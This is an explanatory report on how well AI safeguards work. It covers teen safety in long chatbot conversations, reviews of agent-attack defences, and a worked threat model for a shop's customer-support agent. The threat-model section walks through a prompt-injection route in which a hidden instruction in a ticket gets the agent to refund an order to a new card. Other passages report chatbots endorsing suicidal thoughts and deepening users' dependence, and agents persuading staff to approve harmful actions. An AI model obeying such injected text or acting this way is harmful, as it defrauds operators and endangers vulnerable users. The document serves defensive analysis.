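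In OpenAI's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50% after an update. The company doesn't give the rate before or after the change. If safe responses became 1.5 times as common, the earlier rate was at most 67%, since the later rate can't exceed 100%. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, the earlier rate was at most 50%. Either way, at least a third of the responses in this test did not count as safe before the update.

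That is far from the 2025 figure of 95%. The tests probably differed, since OpenAI designed the later one around cases where the risk became clear only over time. A parent who read only the first figure could easily have concluded that OpenAI had solved the problem of long conversations.

### Why longer conversations fail more often

A chatbot could be more likely to fail in a long conversation than in a short one even if its safeguards never weakened, because each reply is another chance to fail. If each reply independently had a 1% chance of being unsafe, a test of single messages would find a 1% failure rate, but a conversation with 200 replies would have an 87% chance of containing at least one unsafe reply. To show that safeguards weaken during a conversation, a study must find that later replies are more likely to be unsafe than earlier ones.

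*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, scored replies by their position in the conversation. The median safety score fell from about 9.5 for the first reply to 6.5 for the second and 5.5 for the third. But later messages in such a test may also be harder to answer safely, and the test wasn't about self-harm.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) studied conversations of two to five exchanges from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. It selected ones in which the first reply was fine and a later one broke a requirement, so a test of opening messages would have missed every one of these failures. Because of that selection, this part of the study can't show how common such failures are. The paper also cites research in which models did 39% worse on average when users gave a task's instructions over several messages. That research covered ordinary tasks, but it suggests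 that some failures come from a general difficulty in combining information spread across messages.

### Hints, refusals and persistence

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on teenagers, drawn from 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbots. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, and a language model played a teenager aged 13 to 17 for up to 20 exchanges. When a chatbot suggested telling a parent, for example, the researchers copied the conversation and had the simulated teenager agree in one copy and decline in the other.

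They also ran the scenarios with and without a "teen-aware" prompt, which gave the chatbot the user's age range and told it to put safety first.

| Criterion | Failure rate without prompt | With prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Response to indirect suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| All 22 criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |

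The prompt was good at preventing behavior it explicitly discouraged, such as romantic roleplay. It also told chatbots to direct teenagers in immediate danger to emergency help, but that instruction only works if the chatbot recognizes the danger.

These numbers give a rough idea of what age prediction can achieve. If a company recognized 80% of its teenage users and used the prompt only for them, the overall failure rate would be 0.8 × 24.9% + 0.2 × 43.3%, or 28.6%. Recognizing every teenager would lower it to 24.9%. But for indirect suicide risk, the rate would be 52% no matter how accurately the company predicted ages.

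Chatbots often failed to respond safely even when they recognized a risk. Some chatbots save the reasoning they produce before a reply, and Mock and colleagues compared this reasoning with the replies for nine chatbots. When the reasoning didn't identify a risk, 66% of replies failed. When it identified the risk but didn't include every step the situation called for, 58% failed, compared with 14% when it included them all. Sometimes the reasoning identified the risk but deliberately skipped or delayed a step, almost always because the teenager had refused help. A chatbot that respects a refusal to talk about hotlines can therefore drop the subject altogether.

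Some limits also weakened when the teenager kept asking, even without the tactics attackers use to adapt to a filter. Pushback raised the failure rate on mental health diagnosis by 11.8 percentage points without the prompt and by 9.9 points with it.

The failure rates need careful interpretation because a chatbot failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any of the scenario's roughly nine versions. In the comparison between accepting and declining help, the overall failure rates without the prompt were only 19.9% and 23.7%. A failure could also be a missed follow-up question, which is much less serious than harmful advice. A language model scored the replies. On the 58 relevant replies that clinicians had also rated, its agreement with them was 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

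The study also has no single-message baseline, and because it tested models through APIs, it probably leaves out safeguards that exist only in the consumer apps. Twenty exchanges is also short compared with some real use. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) cites two reported suicides of people who had used companion chatbots intensively for weeks or months beforehand, but notes that these accounts don't establish causation.

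Checking chatbot replies for a hostile tone would miss some of the harm. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes simulated conversations in which a warm, sympathetic chatbot deepened a user's dependence and treated suicidal thoughts as normal.

### How little testing involves young people's real behavior

Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth*, reviewed 100 studies of AI and people under 18, published between 2019 and 2026. They searched eight computing venues, screened 735 records, and noted which risks each study reported, which countermeasures it proposed, and whether anyone had built or evaluated them.

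Of the 52 kinds of countermeasure identified in the review, researchers had evaluated 13 (25%), while 24 were still only proposals. The evaluations often measured a component's technical performance rather than whether it protected anyone. No reviewed paper evaluated a safeguard after users had time to adapt to it, although children in some of the studies had worked out how to rephrase a prompt or avoid moderation. A filter that works in a child's first week of use could therefore be much less effective by the third month.

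Of the 100 papers, 71 came from a single conference on human-computer interaction, and the search didn't include medical journals or companies' internal tests. The sample therefore shows a gap in only one research community, and someone elsewhere may have done such a test.

One of the reviewed studies tested classifiers that had been trained to detect sexual risk using conversations in which adults posed as minors. They did poorly on young people's real private conversations on Instagram, and did better when trained on data from young people and given more of each conversation. An adult pretending to be 14 presumably writes what adults expect a 14-year-old to write, so a good score on such data is weak evidence that a classifier protects real teenagers.

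Crisis detectors can also misread slang and exaggeration, flagging a joke about dying of embarrassment and missing real distress that a teenager expresses in the same style. Saha and colleagues report that giving a model short definitions of slang helped little. Richer context reduced both missed crises and false alarms, but required much more computing.

### The lawsuits

The Raine family's suit claims wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The suit alleges that OpenAI had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

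In early 2026, a San Francisco court combined about a dozen such suits into one coordinated proceeding. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about harming themselves. Many of the cases concern adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful-death claims from the plaintiffs' motion, over the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Age prediction and parental controls wouldn't have covered the three adults.

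By December 1, 2026, the proceeding had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest concerns Mathias Habib, who died in April 2026 at 15. His family alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services after he expressed suicidal thoughts. He died before OpenAI announced its safety summaries.

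A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it's a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families argue that design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are product defects. In a case against the companion chatbot company Character.AI, a court treated the app as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about the ideas it expressed, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

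Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general sued the company on October 14, after Florida sued in June. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents, about products that were harmful. They cite the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings and allege that some of its guardrails are easy to get around. If these cases go to trial, courts may have to decide what a company must know about a safeguard before advertising it.

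### Privacy, false alarms and the people who get help

OpenAI said in 2025 that people tell ChatGPT unusually private things, so it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police, although it might refer imminent threats to other people. It keeps safety summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action alleging that outside companies review conversations without users' consent. OpenAI also faces claims that it intervened too little.

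The company also says it wants to connect warning signs without overreacting in ordinary conversations, which is hard because serious cases are rare. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 conversations involve a teenager in serious danger, and that a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would produce 90 correct alerts and 999 false ones. These numbers are invented, but any detector of rare events has this problem.

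An unnecessary alert can do far more damage than an unnecessary hotline message, which only briefly annoys the user, because the alert might reveal a private conversation to a parent who is the cause of the distress. Teenagers who know about the alerts may also say less, which would make their risk harder to detect. It seems sensible to show hotline messages readily and require much stronger evidence before contacting a parent, but then the alert will come later or not at all for a teenager who only hints at self-harm.

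OpenAI tested whether its safety summaries made ordinary chats worse and found no meaningful difference in users' preferences. The result is reassuring about everyday use, but it doesn't show how often the system wrongly treats someone as being at risk.

OpenAI also points out that people use ChatGPT for advice and support, and that hundreds of millions of conversations are safe. That count doesn't measure how many people in distress ChatGPT has helped, but some surely benefit. Saha and colleagues report that some teenagers turned to companion chatbots because they were lonely or had little other support. Abruptly cutting off these teenagers' access could push them toward another chatbot with weaker safeguards, and they would still be lonely.

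## How often mismatches have been counted

No published study seems to measure how often deployed AI safeguards fail to match the threats they are claimed to address, though the literature is large and one may exist. The nearest counts all measure something else, such as the defenses discussed in research papers or the facts companies disclose.

Adding up well-known cases doesn't produce a mismatch rate either. Researchers looked closely at auto mode and the biology classifiers because many people rely on them and a failure would be serious, so such cases may not be representative of deployed safeguards in general.

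### 452 safeguards in the research literature

The largest count comes from *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of malicious attacks on AI agents that covers sources published up to July 2026. The researchers screened 186 sources, including papers, security advisories and incident reports, and kept 98. They identified 284 distinct attacks and 452 distinct safeguards in these sources, and sorted the safeguards by function.

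| Type | What it does | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Keeps malicious content or tools out, for example with a list of approved tools | 247 | 54.6% |
| Detective | Spots suspicious content or behavior | 141 | 31.2% |
| Containment | Limits the damage from an attack that succeeds | 48 | 10.6% |
| Corrective | Repairs what an attack changed, such as an agent's memory | 14 | 3.1% |
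| Recovery | Supports the response afterwards, for example by revoking access | 2 | 0.4% |

The review also records 660 links between a safeguard and an attack, counting a link only if a source explicitly connects the two. For 382 (57.9%), no source had tested the safeguard against that attack. For the other 278, Truong-Le and colleagues rated the protection strong in 32 cases, partial in 107 and limited in 139.

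An untested safeguard may work well, so the 57.9% is not a rate of mismatch. The 139 "limited" ratings aren't a count of mismatches either, because that label covers protection that is weak, indirect, brittle or heavily dependent on assumptions. A filter that targets the right attack but misses most instances of it gets the same rating as one that has little to do with the attack.

The review also doesn't compare the safeguards with what vendors tell their customers. If a company sells a filter as protection against prompt injection, but the only paper about it tests it on jailbreaks, the review would link the filter to jailbreaks and the mismatch would not appear in the data.

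The ratings may also depend on who ran the tests. For each of the three attacks the review examines in detail, the tests come from a paper that presents the attack or a benchmark of such attacks. Four of the five safeguards in those examples were rated "limited" and one "partial". Researchers who want to show that an attack is serious have a reason to include defenses that fail against it, and researchers who present a new defense have a reason to pick attacks it can stop.

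The small share for containment is also hard to interpret, because the review counts a proposal in a single paper as much as a sandbox that millions of people use. The share therefore doesn't show that companies rarely use containment. The review also counts human approval of sensitive actions as containment. A stricter definition would exclude it, since a permission prompt limits nothing once the user approves, and the share would then be even smaller.

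### How much two coders disagreed

Two coders first went through the sources separately. One listed 412 safeguards and the other 218. Only 172 appeared on both lists, or 38% of all the safeguards listed. So the coders often disagreed about what counts as one safeguard, even before classifying any.

On the safeguards that both had listed and classified, they agreed about the type 69% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, because more than half of the safeguards are preventive. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

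$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The review reports a kappa of 0.41, which implies that chance would have produced about 48% agreement. The coders' agreement was 41% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

The coders agreed less often on what each safeguard directly acts on, with 41% agreement and a kappa of 0.37. This suggests that mismatches will be hard to count reliably, because a coder must decide what a safeguard acts on before comparing its claimed effect with its actual one. Truong-Le and colleagues settled the disagreements by rechecking the sources under fixed rules, so the final data are consistent, but another team might still get quite different totals.

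### Flawed tests and unused safeguards

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) checked 72 papers on language models and security for nine pitfalls in research methods. The papers appeared at eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, and every one had at least one pitfall. The papers openly discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that the reviewers considered at least likely to be present.

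The most relevant pitfall, found in 34 of the papers (47%), is generalizing from the models a study tested to models it didn't test. This is a mismatch in the conditions of use, and it can occur even between versions of one model. In an experiment by Evertz and colleagues, the same attacks extracted a secret from one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo 4.6% of the time and from another 16.1% of the time. A company that tested a product on the first version and deployed it on the second would have underestimated its risk more than threefold.

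Every paper had a pitfall partly because the list is long. If a paper had an independent one in four chance of each of the nine pitfalls, it would have a 92% chance of at least one. The list also includes failing to identify the exact model version, which makes a result hard to reproduce but doesn't make it wrong. Fifty-three of the papers had this problem throughout. Roughly half of the papers don't test AI safeguards, because they use language models for other security work, such as finding flaws in software.

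Some recommended safeguards are rarely or never used. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people at 17 organizations who monitor computer networks for attacks. Nearly all mentioned retrieval, in which a model looks up relevant documents before it answers, as a way to reduce made-up output, but only one reported using it. Some proposed training a model further on their own data, but nobody had done that. Nearly all thought they could easily prevent data leaks by running models on their own machines, while 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud models at work.

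These gaps aren't mismatches, because a safeguard that nobody has installed can't address any threat. But they suggest that counting safeguards by asking people or reading policies can be misleading. One security chief described employees who bypassed the company's safeguards by forwarding data to private email accounts to paste it into ChatGPT. Someone counting safeguards from the written policy alone would have recorded a working one. The sample is too small and too dependent on the researchers' own contacts to show how common such gaps are, and most participants worked in Europe.

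### What developers disclose

To find a mismatch, an outsider needs to know what a company claims, what the safeguard does and how the company tested it. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) checked how much of this was public for 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. The index has eight safety fields for each agent, and they found no public information for 135 of the 240 fields (56%).

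For 25 of the 30 agents, developers disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and 23 agents had no information about third-party testing. Agents that businesses use to automate their work had the most missing information, with 66% of safety fields empty, compared with 44% for chat products. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only 4 of the 13 most autonomous agents. An evaluation of the underlying model can miss dangers that arise only when the model has tools and memory.

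HubSpot, for example, reports that an outside firm tried to break into its Breeze agents, but it hasn't published the firm's methods or results, so customers can't tell which attacks the test covered.

A blank field doesn't prove that a safeguard or test is missing, because Staufer and colleagues used only public information and ran no tests. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but the developers of only four agents sent substantive comments. Some of the nine agents with no documented guardrails may have guardrails that their developers haven't disclosed, perhaps to avoid helping attackers.

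The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped produce, similarly found limited evidence on how effective safeguards are across the many real-world uses of AI (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It also found that developers vary widely in how much they share. In an earlier update in the *International AI Safety Report* series, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) partly blame the limited evidence on the speed of development, which makes it hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data.

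The 2026 report covers evidence published before December 2025, so it doesn't include much of the best research on single systems, such as the independent tests of auto mode and Cisco Talos's study of hackers' logs. Those studies help users of the systems they cover, but they don't show how many other systems have the same problems.

Researchers may also pay too little attention to deployment. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) searched the titles of 28,560 papers from three major AI conferences for keywords and estimated that training topics outnumbered deployment topics by a factor of 8 to 12. This method is crude, but the gap is probably too large to be explained by that alone.

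### Why published cases can mislead

Even a perfect count of published cases could be far from the true rate, because a surprising failure makes a better paper than a safeguard that quietly works. If $m$ is the true share of safeguards with a mismatch, $f$ is the chance that someone publishes a study of a mismatched safeguard, and $g$ is the same chance for a sound one, then the share of mismatches among published cases is

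$$m_{\text{published}} = \frac{mf}{mf + (1-m)g}$$

If 10% of safeguards were mismatched, and mismatched safeguards were ten times as likely to be studied, 53% of the published cases would be mismatches. But companies prefer to publish their successes. If sound safeguards were instead ten times as likely to be published, the share would be about 1%. Both biases exist, and nobody knows which is stronger. Truong-Le and colleagues list publication bias among the limitations of their review but don't estimate its direction.

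Studies that start from accidents have a similar problem. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* also collected 52 publicly reported AI incidents from 2016 to January 2026 and judged whether a set of layered safeguards would have prevented each one. This helps find missing protection, but it leaves out the incidents that safeguards prevented. It also evaluates a hypothetical set of safeguards instead of the ones companies had in place.

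Selective disclosure can make the true rate of mismatches impossible to determine. Suppose researchers examined the five agents in the index whose developers disclose internal results and found a serious mismatch in one. The rate among all 30 agents could be anywhere from 3%, if the other 25 had no serious mismatches, to 87%, if all 25 had them. If the 25 resembled the five, the rate would be 20%, but companies that publish their tests may well be more careful than those that don't.

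Whether a coder records a mismatch can also depend on how the threat is defined. Anthropic's biology classifiers fit fairly well if the threat is a beginner who needs sustained guidance, but short conversations leave a clear gap if the threat is any help with biological weapons. A coder could reasonably record either a match or a mismatch. Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM in the Middle* that researchers often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. A coder who does the same will miss every mismatch in which a vendor sells a filter for one and tests it on the other.

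### A study that would give a rate

A study could avoid many of these problems by drawing safeguards at random from a list of those in use (a sampling frame). To build it, researchers could take the agents in the index, add consumer chatbots and separately sold filters, and collect every public statement that a safeguard in one of these products reduces a particular harm. Each entry would pair one safeguard with one claim.

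The list would never be complete. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's warning that its safeguards "should not be construed as a definitive or comprehensive list". The index also favors large companies and popular products, so a study based on it would provide little evidence about small vendors. But the researchers could still state which products their rate covers.

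Two coders would then assess each entry separately. They would compare the claim with the evidence on each of the five parts of a checkable claim, and record a match, a mismatch or "can't tell". This is how they might code an invented filter that a vendor advertises as protection against data theft by email:

| Part | Claim | What the vendor tested | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | An outsider who sends an email | An outsider who sends an email | Match |
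| Route | Hidden instructions in the email | Hidden instructions in the email | Match |
| Harm | Customer records leave the company | The model repeats a secret word | Can't tell |
| Conditions of use | An assistant that can send mail, facing attackers who adapt | A model without tools, facing a fixed list of attacks | Mismatch |
| Measured effect | Blocks 98% of attackers | Blocks 98% of single attempts | Mismatch |

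Evertz and colleagues offer a good model for this step. They wrote detailed guidelines, tried them on a few papers, and assigned each paper two reviewers who couldn't see each other's verdicts. The pairs then discussed their differences, and a larger group settled the hardest cases. A mismatch study should also publish how often its coders agreed before discussion, separately for each of the five parts. In a single combined rate, a minor difference in the conditions of use would count as much as a filter aimed at the wrong harm.

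The required number of safeguards follows from a standard formula:

$$n = \frac{z^2 \, p(1-p)}{e^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.10^2} \approx 96$$

Here $z = 1.96$ corresponds to 95% confidence, $e$ is the margin of error (ten percentage points), and $p$ is the expected rate. Since nobody knows the rate, the calculation uses 50%, which requires the largest sample. If the coders found mismatches in 40 of 96 safeguards, the researchers could report a rate of 42%, plus or minus about ten points. A margin of five points would require about 384 safeguards.

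The formula assumes that the safeguards are independent, but one company's safeguards probably resemble each other, since the same people design and test them. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by $1 + (k-1)\rho$, where $k$ is the number of safeguards per company and $\rho$ measures how similar they are. With four safeguards per company and a modest $\rho$ of 0.2, the study would need about 154 safeguards.

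The margin of error doesn't cover coding errors either. If coders misjudged one in ten mismatches and one in ten matches, a true mismatch rate of 10% would be measured as 18%, and a larger sample wouldn't correct this.

Missing information would probably be a bigger obstacle than sample size. If the coders couldn't judge 56% of the safeguards, the share of safety fields left blank in the index, they would have verdicts on only 42 of the 96. If half of those 42 were mismatches, the true share of mismatches in the sample could be anywhere from 22% to 78%. Adding more safeguards with the same gaps would barely narrow that range.

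The researchers could fill some of the gaps by testing products themselves, as FAR.AI did with four companies' models, or by asking companies for confidential access to their test records. New laws may also help. Bengio and colleagues report that the European Union and California now have transparency requirements for some AI developers, though in early 2026 it was too soon to assess their effects.

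A rate from such a study would still count a filter with a thousand users the same as one with a hundred million. To decide what to fix first, a company or regulator would also need to know how many people depend on each safeguard and how much harm its failure would cause.

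## Building a threat model for an agent application

A team about to deploy an agent can't wait for someone to measure how often safeguards don't match the threats they are claimed to address, but it can write a threat model for its own application and estimate how much harm each safeguard would prevent there. Many teams apparently don't do this. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) says that developers already run agents in production while the threat models lag behind, though this is an impression from talking to security teams, not a count.

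Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle customer support. The agent will read tickets, look up customers in the database, send email and issue refunds. Ten employees will supervise it through a web console. The shop and its numbers are invented.

### Listing harms and drawing the system

The shop's team starts with harms, because a team that starts from a product it has already bought will tend to list the threats that product handles. It writes down four:

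- The shop pays refunds it doesn't owe.
- A customer's records reach somebody else.
- Customers receive false or fraudulent email from the shop's own address.
- Customers with a valid claim don't get their refund.

The fourth harm is easy to forget because it can happen without an attacker. It belongs on the list because most safeguards against the first harm make it worse.

Next, the team draws a data-flow diagram or describes the flows in sentences. Tickets flow from a public web form to the agent. The agent sends queries to the database and gets records back. It passes messages to an email service and refund requests to a payment company. Employees send the agent instructions from the console. The agent keeps notes on each customer and reads them the next time that customer writes.

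An ordinary diagram would show the agent as a single process. *Taking MAESTRO in STRIDE*, an article from the security consultancy Bishop Fox, argues that STRIDE breaks down here because an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor all at once. The team can avoid this problem by drawing the language model, its notes, and the ordinary code that carries out its tool calls as separate elements. Separating the model from the code is particularly useful because the code can then check a request before transferring any money.

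The diagram needs four trust boundaries. The first is between the web form and the model, because anyone can write a ticket. The second is between the notes and the model, because an earlier hostile ticket may have shaped the notes. The third is between the model and the code behind its tools, because a model that has just read a stranger's text might request anything. The fourth is between the console and everything else, because a thief could be using an employee's login.

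### Tracing routes from actors to harms

The team then names whoever or whatever could cause each harm: strangers who write tickets, employees, people with a stolen password or key, and the agent itself, which can refund the wrong order without any attack. Leaving out the agent's own errors would be a serious mistake. In the 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, a wrong action by the model was a factor about six times as often as prompt injection.

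For each actor, the team writes the steps that lead to the harm. This is the route for a doctored ticket:

1. A stranger complains about a late parcel and hides an instruction in the ticket to refund somebody's order to a new card.
2. The model reads the ticket and follows the instruction.
3. The model requests the refund.
4. The shop's code passes the request to the payment company.
5. The payment company pays.

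An honest mistake by the agent starts at step 3, as does fraud by an employee who tells the agent to refund a friend. A thief who has stolen the agent's key can start at step 4. Even a very good filter on tickets at step 1 does nothing about these routes, while a check at step 4 can cover most of them. The team could have bought the filter without noticing this gap, because the filter looks either useful or irrelevant for each route on its own, and the gap is visible only when the team lists all the routes together.

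### What the agent-specific methods add

Several published methods promise to make the list of routes more complete for AI systems. Two of them modify STRIDE. Bandara, Hass and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRIDE*, keep its six categories and add a seventh for attacks on agents, such as prompt injection, planting false context and unsafe tool calls. Their software also reads the system diagram and writes the list of threats. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, reinterpret the six categories instead. Tampering becomes the poisoning of data or models, for example, and elevation of privilege becomes getting a model to break its safety rules. (A different method from 2021 has the same name.)

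For the shop, adding a category is safer than reinterpreting the old ones. Spoofing in standard STRIDE covers a thief who logs in with an employee's password, while in STRIDE-AI it covers someone who imitates a trusted model's interface to collect users' prompts. A team that used only the reinterpreted categories could leave the stolen password off its list of threats.

*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) presents MAESTRO, which divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model to the marketplace where agents interact with users, and lists threats for each. The analyst then looks for attacks that cross layers. In one example, an attacker breaks in through the hosting infrastructure and plants false data in the agent's data store, which corrupts the next version of the model. Using MAESTRO, the shop would see that it needs to protect its monitoring tools,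 since an attacker who controls them can hide bad refunds. *MAESTRO v2* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) expands the framework to ten layers and entered open peer review in June.

The shortest of these methods is a list of ten risks from OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security flaws. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) covers hijacked goals, misused tools, leaked credentials, poisoned memory and failures that spread from one system to the next. Another entry, which the shop might not have thought of, is an agent persuading an employee to approve something harmful with a polished explanation. That matters if the shop plans to have employees approve large refunds.

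*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) builds attack–defense trees for a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians. An attack–defense tree is an attack tree with each safeguard attached to the steps it makes harder. The paper's main addition is to split each attack into preconditions, which give the attacker a foothold, and the execution that follows.

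The table compares each method's headings with the shop's four routes. "No" means that none of the method's headings would prompt an analyst to consider the route, although a careful one might think of it anyway.

| Method | Injected tickets | Agent's mistakes | Dishonest staff | Stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTRIDE | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| STRIDE-AI's six categories | Yes | No | No | No |
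| MAESTRO (2025) | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| OWASP's ten risks | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Healthcare trees | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |

All five methods cover injected tickets, but none fully covers the agent's own mistakes, because most of their headings describe attacks. A shop that used only one of them would probably overestimate how much of its risk comes from prompt injection.

### The evidence behind these methods

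The evidence for most of them is thin. Bandara and colleagues trained ASTRIDE's models on about 1,200 synthetic diagrams and set aside a sixth for testing, but report no accuracy figure. Instead, they show that the models' errors fell during training and give examples from before and after. In one, a model found only prompt injection before training, but afterward it also found poisoned context and unsafe tool calls. Those are two of the threats the training was meant to teach, so the example doesn't show that ASTRIDE finds most of the threats to a real system.

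The test of STRIDE-AI is closer to the shop's situation. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz attacked a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read its customers' emails. They ran 50 prompts three times each, and 80% of the attacks succeeded. After they stripped formatting from retrieved documents and put markers around the emails, 15% succeeded. But the prompts were another fixed list, and markers around untrusted text are much the same idea as spotlighting, which did badly against adaptive attackers. The result also mostly measures those two safeguards, which a team could have added without using STRIDE-AI.

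Huang reports no evaluation of MAESTRO. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) uses it to identify and rank the risks of an agent that monitors a computer network, which shows that people can use MAESTRO but not that they find more threats with it. Sotiropoulos and colleagues tie most of the entries in OWASP's list to real incidents, and OWASP (2025) says that more than 100 experts helped write the list. Incidents are good evidence that a risk is real, but they're weaker evidence about which risks are most common, and they can't show which risks the list omits.

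None of this is comparable to the experiments on standard STRIDE, which measured what share of the known threats people found. For one agent with four tools, the shop can probably get most of the benefit by tracing its own routes and then checking OWASP's ten entries for anything it missed. This might take an afternoon. MAESTRO seems more worthwhile for a company with many agents that pass work to each other.

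### What an attack–defense score leaves out

Nagaraja and Bahsi go further than the others by scoring safeguards as well as listing threats. They use part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the standard way to rate software flaws:

$$E = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

A higher $E$ means an easier attack. The four factors represent how remotely the attacker can work, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires, and whether a legitimate user has to do something. Since nobody has data on an unbuilt system, Nagaraja and Bahsi take the values from similar flaws that others have already rated. When an attacker has several alternatives, they use the highest score. A whole attack is only as easy as its harder stage:

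$$E_{\text{path}} = \min(E_{\text{preconditions}}, E_{\text{execution}})$$

Prompt injection against the healthcare assistant starts with a score of 3.89. Binding sessions to users' devices, which hardens just one precondition, lowers it to 2.84. Prompt guardrails alone lower it to 2.22, and hardening every precondition lowers it to 1.62. Then adding human approval for important actions leaves the score at 1.62, because the preconditions are still the harder stage.

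This helps identify safeguards that duplicate each other. It also shows why all of the shop's protection has to come at later stages. Anyone who can send a ticket can send a doctored one, and the shop wants everyone to be able to send tickets, so it can't harden this stage.

The scores have problems, though. Nagaraja and Bahsi assume that guardrails raise an attack's complexity from low to high, so a filter that stops 10% of attacks gets the same credit as one that stops 90%. They also hold the damage fixed, so a cap that limited each bad refund to $50 wouldn't change the score. Monitoring doesn't change it either, although they agree that monitoring reduces the overall risk. They present the scores as a tool for ranking and comparison, but 13 of the 15 attack paths have the same score before any safeguards are applied (7.5 out of 10, once damage is included).

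### Calculating the harm removed

The shop can get a more useful comparison from the formula for how much harm a safeguard removes. The team considers three safeguards:

- A ticket filter, which is a separate model that reads each ticket and blocks those with hidden instructions.
- A refund cap, enforced by ordinary code that the agent can't change. The agent can refund up to $50 on an order without help, and up to $2,000 a day in total. Anything beyond that waits for an employee.
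- A record lock. The database returns only the records of the customer who wrote the ticket, and the agent can send email only to that customer's address on file.

In the table, the numbers in brackets are the share seen and the share stopped. The result is in percentage points of the shop's total expected harm.

| Route | Share of harm | Ticket filter | Refund cap | Record lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
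| Injected tickets | 40% | 36.0 (100% × 90%) | 16.0 (50% × 80%) | 18.0 (50% × 90%) |
| Agent's mistakes | 30% | 0 | 14.4 (60% × 80%) | 9.0 (40% × 75%) |
| Dishonest staff | 20% | 0 | 4.0 (50% × 40%) | 2.0 (50% × 20%) |
| Stolen credentials | 10% | 0 | 3.0 (50% × 60%) | 3.0 (50% × 60%) |
| Total | 100% | 36.0 | 37.4 | 32.0 |

The cap limits only the harm from bad refunds, which is about half of the harm from each route. It works less well against employees because they know about the limit and can stay under it.

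If the filter stops 90% of injected tickets, it removes 36% of all harm, about the same as the cap. If it stops only 10%, as might happen once attackers adapt their wording, it removes 4%. Attackers can also adapt to the cap, for example by using injected tickets to try to steal customer records instead of seeking refunds. If they all did this, the cap would do nothing about injected tickets, but it would still remove 21.4% of the harm through the other routes.

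The cap and the lock prevent different harms, so their reductions can be added, for a total of 69.4%. Of the remaining 30.6 points of harm, 6 come from injected tickets. Adding the filter would remove 5.4 of those 6 points if it stops 90% of that harm, or 0.6 if it stops 10%. Dishonest staff account for 14 points, so the shop would do better to require a second employee's approval for refunds that a colleague requests than to buy a better filter.

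The cap also means that some customers with a valid claim will have to wait. If the shop makes 1,000 refunds a week and 5% of them exceed $50, employees have 50 to review, about ten each working day. That's probably few enough for them to stay attentive, unlike the developers who clicked through Claude Code's prompts before auto mode took over. With a limit of $10, there might be hundreds, and employees would soon check them much less carefully.

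### If the likelihoods are guesses

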